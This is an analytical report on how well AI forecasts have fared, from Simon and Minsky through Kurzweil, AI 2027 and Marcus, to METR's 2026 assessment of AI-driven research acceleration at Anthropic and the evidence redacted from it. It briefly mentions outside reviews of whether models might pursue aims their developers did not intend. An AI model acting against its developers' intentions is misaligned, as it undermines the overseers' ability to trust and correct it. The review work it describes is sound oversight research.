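In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In a model with one representative investor, this means the releases lowered expected growth or made extreme outcomes seem less likely. But if some investors bought bonds because they feared for their future wages, yields could have fallen even as those investors came to expect faster growth.

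## The record of individual predictions since the 1950s

People who doubt that AI will soon transform the world often point out that experts have predicted this before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

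None of them was extending a measured trend. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced these predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that many early researchers thought a program that played great chess would capture the essence of human thought. But the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess. Minsky pointed to programs that learned games and handled simple language. A 1982 article in Fortune called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers got a simple program to work and took it for the beginning of a truly intelligent one.

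Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only the last million or so were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby, and then to a Newton, would mostly be a matter of money. This assumes that whatever took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, and nothing in his argument points to 1978 in particular.

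Some of the most quoted predictions look less foolish in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was unreliable, even giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, still attributes the quotation to Minsky.

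### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser puts the peak of the early optimism between 1956 and 1973, and even then many experts didn't share it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022.

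After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against promising too much again. People who later searched for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, so the popular story that experts have promised it in every decade is wrong about that period.

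### A database of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of these 95 predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

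The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of them (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory did poorly, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

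Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to do well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets neither repetition nor feedback.

The sample is a weak point, however. As MIRI notes, people who thought AI was near were more likely to publish a prediction. Muehlhauser examined 65 of the individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If experts and amateurs were talking to each other, their similar answers are less surprising.

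The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because by 2012 only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed, and most of the others were still open. For example, a 2010 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 falls in the suspicious range, but nobody yet knows whether it is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain about any date, which doesn't mean expecting a later one.

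### The first forecasts from hardware

Unlike Simon's, the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 started from a measured trend. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who made two of them, and the AI scientist David Waltz extended the growth of computing power until it matched their estimates of the human brain's. In 1988 Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. He estimated that matching a brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but nobody knew how to turn it into intelligence.

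In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power and computers would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Both predictions were too early. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but a $1,000 graphics card in 2019 performed roughly 10¹⁴.

Kurzweil's other well-known date, 2029 for a computer to pass the Turing test, looks much better. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's own bet requires much longer interviews, so whether his date was too early or too late depends on how strict the test is.

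Armstrong and Sotala call forecasts of this kind "Moore's law hence AI" and identify the gap in them. Computing power grows through steady work by many engineers, and people can forecast that growth fairly well. But the growth is enough to produce AI only if no new insight is needed, and forecasters often left out that step of the argument. Cotra's biological anchors had the same problem thirty years later, although she gave a range of possible requirements.

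### Do old failures count against the new claim?

The usual argument from this history is a version of the outside view:

1. Past predictions of rapid progress towards human-level AI failed.
2. The present prediction is of the same kind.
3. People should therefore discount it.

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was necessarily wrong, because human-level AI has not yet arrived. These failures do not show how far away it is. Another hundred predictions for 1980 would have made the list of failures longer without making AI any further off. The seventy years that researchers have tried without success are evidence, but Davidson's method, which counts those years, still gave about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

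The failed predictions show that the forecasters' methods didn't work. That is a good reason to ignore their dates, but it isn't evidence for a late date. Recent expert panels mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, so forecasts of AI haven't always been too optimistic.

It is also unclear what counts as "the same kind". Sceptics compare today's claim with Simon's and Minsky's. But Kurzweil also used the outside view, as Armstrong and Sotala point out. He grouped AI with computing technologies that improve exponentially and concluded that it would do the same. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, looks instead at people such as Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who devoted their careers to AI. Matthews once thought they were making a bad bet, and he now says it turned out better than anything he had imagined. That group has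 an excellent record, though partly because Matthews is remembering the people whose bets made them well known.

Today's forecasters seem more comparable to Moravec than to Simon, who had no chart of what computers could do from year to year. Moravec had a chart, but it measured hardware, and his forecast failed because he had to guess what the hardware would make possible. METR's chart, which today's forecasters use, measures success at tasks, including some that AI researchers do, so predicting the automation of research from it takes much less guesswork. Forecasters still have to guess, mainly about whether AI can choose good questions and recognise good answers.

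People who accept the comparison must still decide how much to discount new forecasts. Moravec was forecasting 22 years ahead, and 38 years have now passed, so his milestone has taken at least 1.7 times as long as he expected. If errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, an equally wrong two-year forecast would be about a year and a half late. If forecasters instead tend to be wrong by a fixed number of years, it would be sixteen years late. The argument gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

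The difficulty of predicting insights is another reason for caution about any date. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and whose solution nobody can therefore sensibly predict. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in September 2026 AI solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This weakens the assumption that such insights have to come from people, but it doesn't make them easier to predict. Todd, who follows AI for a living, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving any of the seven by the end of 2027.

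### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected AI products to earn back their training costs by 2023. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025 he described models working in "bureaucracies", in which several copies call on one another and check each other's work, much as today's agents do. He expected AI assistants to take off in 2026 without any visible effect on economic growth.

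He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate political camps, and enough new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024. He also thought developers would train agents largely on games, but they used mathematics, programming and web research.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded the claims about 2022 through 2024. Of 35 claims, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or unclear, and 7 were wrong. Accuracy fell from seven of nine claims about 2022 to seven of sixteen about 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, this is a good record for a detailed story in which each year's events build on guesses about the year before.

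Kokotajlo's better-known scenario, *AI 2027*, contains more numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored it by pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, in the scenario the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, a pace of about a third.

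| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought aggregating this way was worse and didn't use it for their headline figure. The choice of baseline mattered even more for time horizons. The horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace in their originally published graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model behind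 the scenario.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the change came from new data, but they had also dropped old predictions from the count, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which the scenario had predicted badly. They said their biggest error among the measured quantities was in predicting public concern about AI. The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI companies' efforts into a national project by mid-2026, which had not happened.

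Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would delay the scenario but not change its outcome. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it would come somewhat later because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. According to METR's later findings at Anthropic, events are ahead of the scenario on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research.

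The scores so far mostly test predictions that other people who follow AI trends would also have made. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who doubts that AI will transform the economy by 2029, has said he expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about then. A good score for 2025 and 2026 is evidence against the prediction that AI would stall, but it can't show whether Barnett or Kokotajlo is right about what follows.

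### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics have made predictions too, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made more than most. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. In 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that systems based on deep learning would soon stop improving, the prediction failed badly, since such systems earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

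Marcus reads the essay more narrowly, as predicting that simply making language models larger would bring slower gains and that reasoning errors and invented facts would persist. In 2025 he called it "bang on" in most respects, but conceded that he had not anticipated how well OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He has a point, since developers did turn to reinforcement learning and tools, and models still make things up. But the essay's title gave no date or measure, and progress continued by other means. Simon could have defended his chess prediction in much the same way, since a computer did eventually become champion.

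Marcus's short-term predictions have done better. By his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were right, including that AGI would not arrive and that agents would remain unreliable. His predictions for 2026 are more mixed. He expected AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections, and it did, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. He also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but in November 2026 Anthropic went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. That isn't a clear miss, because he had added that valuations might rise before they fell.

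Marcus was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in AI mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Within fifteen months, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

A much larger count is more favourable to Marcus. davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from his posts since 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT check them against the evidence up to March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, especially in his specific technical criticisms. But a claim that current systems can't do something is much easier to get right than a forecast of what the next ones will do. Pinker defends the tests that Marcus and a colleague set for AI as scientific probes of how the models work, rather than bets their case depends on. That is fair, but it also means the results are weak evidence about next year's models.

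Other sceptics have done worse. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, one of the most widely cited sceptics, and found both the predictions and the reasoning behind them poor. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. In January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier, although their time horizons had grown roughly tenfold over that year.

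The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a better example by attaching dates to his predictions in January 2018 and reviewing them every New Year. He has now retired the original prediction tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that few dates remain and many things have gone in directions nobody expected.

### Why the scores disagree

The way people collect predictions can determine the result. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for predictions that came true. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, keeps a fairer list and found that the predictions she had evaluated for 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be correct because they used different kinds of predictions. Taylor collected ones that people had chosen to make in public,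 such as Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and people who expect nothing remarkable seldom make public predictions. Todd relied heavily on surveys and panels in which everyone got the same questions.

The sample can also be biased because successful predictions get more attention. *What 2026 Looks Like* drew attention partly because so much of it came true, and nobody has scored all the forgotten scenarios from 2021. *AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect because it was famous before anyone could check it.

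Vague wording gives graders a lot of freedom. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Archive counts this as false because the number of radiologists has grown, but Hinton's forecast was about who would read scans better, not about how many radiologists would have jobs. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", and her readers argued over whether Amodei had meant lines of code or economically useful code.

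Grading a prediction as simply true or false also hides the size of the error. One person on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marked the prediction false, but AI solved one of the problems less than nine months after the deadline. The median forecast in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers was off by decades for the same kind of milestone.

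Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades him. His admirers cite a figure of 86%, but Luu checked the predictions behind it and found that 7% were accurate. Volunteers judged about half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 right and about half wrong, and *Assessing Kurzweil* called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers graded 105 more statements and judged over half of them clearly wrong. Forecasters who grade themselves, including Marcus, Kokotajlo, Brooks and Todd, know what they meant by vague wording, but they also have a reputation to protect.

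Using AI to grade predictions removes vanity but still requires judgment. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* also used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to grade some of the claims. On a scale from 0 to 2, its grades differed from the author's by 0.75 on average, and it graded one prediction about 2030 as if that year had already passed. Later models are much better, but they still have to interpret vague predictions.

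A verdict can also go out of date within months. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027. It found three of the main predictions on track, one wrong and four too early or too uncertain to call. It also judged AI revenue well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, because even the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion.

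## What insiders know and how far to trust their confidence

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff already used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anyone who followed AI only through product launches would not have known that Model 2 existed.

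Staff at AI companies also see measurements that outsiders don't. When METR (2026) evaluated another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Mowshowitz reports that for its longer assessment of Anthropic, METR also saw data on the main stages of training and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Insiders know which expensive experiments failed, and companies seldom announce those failures. They can also run AI on a scale that no ordinary customer could afford. Peter Wildeford guesses that companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their own models as members of the public do.

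Insiders' knowledge covers only part of the argument for compressed progress. An Anthropic engineer may have a good idea of how capable next year's model will be, but has no private evidence about how quickly a hospital can complete a drug trial.

### How unreleased models change the forecast

METR's assessment showed that the unreleased models make it hard to explain Anthropic's recent progress as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. On METR's chart, scores on Anthropic's capabilities index have lately risen by about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, so that pace must have been about 15. If the recent trend continues, scores should rise by 58 points over the next two years, compared with about 31 if Mythos was a single jump and progress returns to its earlier pace.

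*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws the chart in several ways, and the results suggest a position between these two. The version that fits well has a large jump with Mythos and then progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, which would add about 50 points in two years. The unreleased models are therefore strong evidence against the slowest forecast but weaker evidence for choosing between the other two. They may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because two of them share dates with public models, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same trained models.

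Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, so even the best outside check so far relied on what insiders had measured.

### Money, selection and shared assumptions

People who run AI companies profit when others believe that AI is about to become much more powerful, because that belief attracts investors, customers and recruits. Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks after METR published its assessment.

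But insiders do not always have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, includes a threshold for faster progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Because this is a safety threshold, the company has a reason to prefer a low estimate. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which makes it more credible than an interview, although lawyers also tend to include every risk they can think of.

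Anthropic's revenue is another counterexample to the idea that insiders always exaggerate. In early 2025 the company reportedly projected revenue of up to $34.5 billion for 2027. By September 2026 its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to Todd.

A subtler problem is selection: AI companies may attract researchers who already expect superintelligence soon. Suppose that one in ten qualified researchers expects it within a few years, and that these researchers are nine times as likely as the others to join a leading AI company. Half of the company's researchers would then hold this view before seeing any private evidence. An outsider who learned this proportion might wrongly conclude that they had seen something alarming at the company.

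Insiders also talk to each other, read the same internal charts and often share assumptions about what they mean. If the errors of any two employees have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the opinions of 130 of them is about as accurate as averaging two independent opinions. Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff was therefore less informative than a poll of 130 people with independent errors would have been.

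Self-reports have their own bias. METR found that programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own code figures, writing that an eightfold increase in lines per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Companies can also draw the wrong conclusion from a self-report. When Anthropic published the 4x productivity figure for Mythos Preview, it added that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40x. In Redwood Research's response, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the true uplift was only about 1.55x, but that about 5x would be enough to double progress. Anthropic thus reported a larger effect than Greenblatt believed, but drew a more reassuring conclusion from it. By October, when METR estimated that progress had doubled, staff were reporting a speedup of 12x, far short of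 40x. The polls are too imprecise to establish the real threshold, but they suggest that Anthropic's was too high. Greenblatt was wrong too, since he had expected much less acceleration this year than METR found.

### Scoring company leaders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have made several forecasts with dates attached.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
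|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Late, and still untrue of many companies |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" arrives | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly right for programming, late elsewhere |
| Altman, June 2025: AI will probably produce novel insights | 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
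| Altman, October 2025: an automated research "intern" (a company goal) | September 2026 | No agreed test |
| Altman, October 2025: a true automated AI researcher (a company goal) | March 2028 | Open |

Amodei's forecast about code came true much sooner at Anthropic than elsewhere. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products. If that means about 90%, Anthropic took at most seventeen months to reach the level Amodei had expected in three to six. At Google, AI was generating about half of new code in 2026. Insiders may generalise too readily from their own companies, which adopt AI faster than almost anyone else.

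Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. AI has now solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. But METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. The forecast has a few months left and will probably turn out to be wrong.

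Critics accuse Amodei of always placing human-level AI two or three years away. In 2023 he said a model might, within two or three years, seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour-long conversation. By early 2025 he was forecasting AI that could do the work of a "country of geniuses". The dates moved, but the second milestone is also much harder than the first.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Superforecasters, academic experts and Todd himself had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Trusting the experts over the chief executives would therefore have led to worse forecasts of capabilities, though not of jobs or economic growth.

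Todd's rule is an informal summary of recent events, and it is unclear how to extend it to longer forecasts. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when Altman announced it. If things take one to three times as long as leaders expect, the researcher could arrive as late as January 2033. If leaders are instead up to a year too early, however far ahead they are forecasting, the latest date is March 2029. Forecasts made six months ahead can't show which version is right. The rule also understates how wrong some leaders have been. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 is already off by nearly a year.

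### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's assessment was meant to let outsiders rely less on Anthropic's word. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. Tadepalli, who puts AI's share at less than half, would need to see those reasons.

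Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. Brinsa points out that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it.

Companies have a serious reason to withhold evidence that they have found faster ways to improve AI, because the best evidence may also explain what those ways are. Evidence about other risks seems easier to disclose. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions were unimportant to the conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause great harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state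 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published chart. That may be so, but METR had already taken this evidence into account when it estimated about 2x, with 1.3x and 3x both plausible, so a reader who goes above that range because of the hidden evidence is counting it twice. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling.

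Relying on METR's judgment also has risks. METR needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. None of this suggests that 2x is wrong, but it makes a second evaluator with different staff and connections worth having.

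### Two versions of the August report

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, credited AI with a large speed-up of the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

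The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is about as wide as METR's, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is almost one half. Anthropic leaned towards a lower figure, so it presumably thought the chance was smaller. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

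Anthropic disclosed some of its doubts. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before, and Axios reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but disagreed about speed, which is what forecasters most wanted to know.

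METR had already criticised the previous report, from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the resulting risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic was using it to decide whether it could rule out a dangerous level of capability.

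Five of the 16 participants at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk can bias a survey toward lower risk, even if everyone is honest.

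METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. No such check exists for a model like Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use.

### When to defer

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, and asks why they needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them. That is a fair criticism of people who assumed the companies were just advertising. But Anthropic's public statements did not all imply the same number. In April it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a doubling, and in August as still less than a doubling. People who relied on these statements would have been surprised in November,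 while those who relied on the staff polls would have expected too much. With Greenblatt's weights for algorithms and training compute, an uplift of 12x makes overall progress almost three times as fast, whereas METR's estimate is about twice as fast.

How much weight an insider's confidence deserves depends on what they would have said if the facts were different. Suppose an outsider gives a 20% chance to a dramatic speed-up within two years. A chief executive might sound confident 90% of the time if the speed-up is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't. Hearing that confidence should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 27%. An awkward admission can be much stronger evidence. If the executive would make it 45% of the time when the speed-up is coming and only 5% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise from 20% to 69%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning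 is why Anthropic's private remark that it might already have passed its own threshold deserves more weight than a confident interview.

Insiders deserve the most trust on what they have measured, such as whether a better model exists and how it scores, and on what will happen in the next few months. They deserve less when colleagues with the same data disagree. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, so outsiders can't defer to insiders on that question. Insiders also have little private evidence about most of the obstacles to AI bringing a century of scientific progress in a decade, and an economist or a drug developer may know more.

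Changes of mind are also more informative than long-held beliefs. A company can end up full of people who expected rapid progress before they joined, but this selection effect doesn't explain why a sceptic who already works there starts to expect it too.

### Disclosures that would help

Some improvements to these surveys would take very little effort. METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally and let respondents give any probability, or at least choose one below 1%. Greenblatt wants companies to publish the exact questions and how long people spent answering. He also wants senior researchers to give their own estimates of a clearly defined uplift, and would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys so that results can be compared across companies.

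Companies could also publish growth rates without publishing their methods. METR recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on each input to research. An index of computing power for experiments, set to 100 in 2024, would do much to settle Tadepalli's objection without revealing how any algorithm works. Rivals would learn something about Anthropic's priorities, but less than they could from the material it removed.

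More people could read, in confidence, the evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see METR's full report. Mowshowitz also notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff would have access like that of employees, and that the company would no longer be able to veto their reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, so how much the reports reveal will depend on how narrow those redactions are.

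Disclosure also has to be quick. The August report covered models from mid-July, and METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months later. AI systems' time horizons have recently been doubling in about that time.
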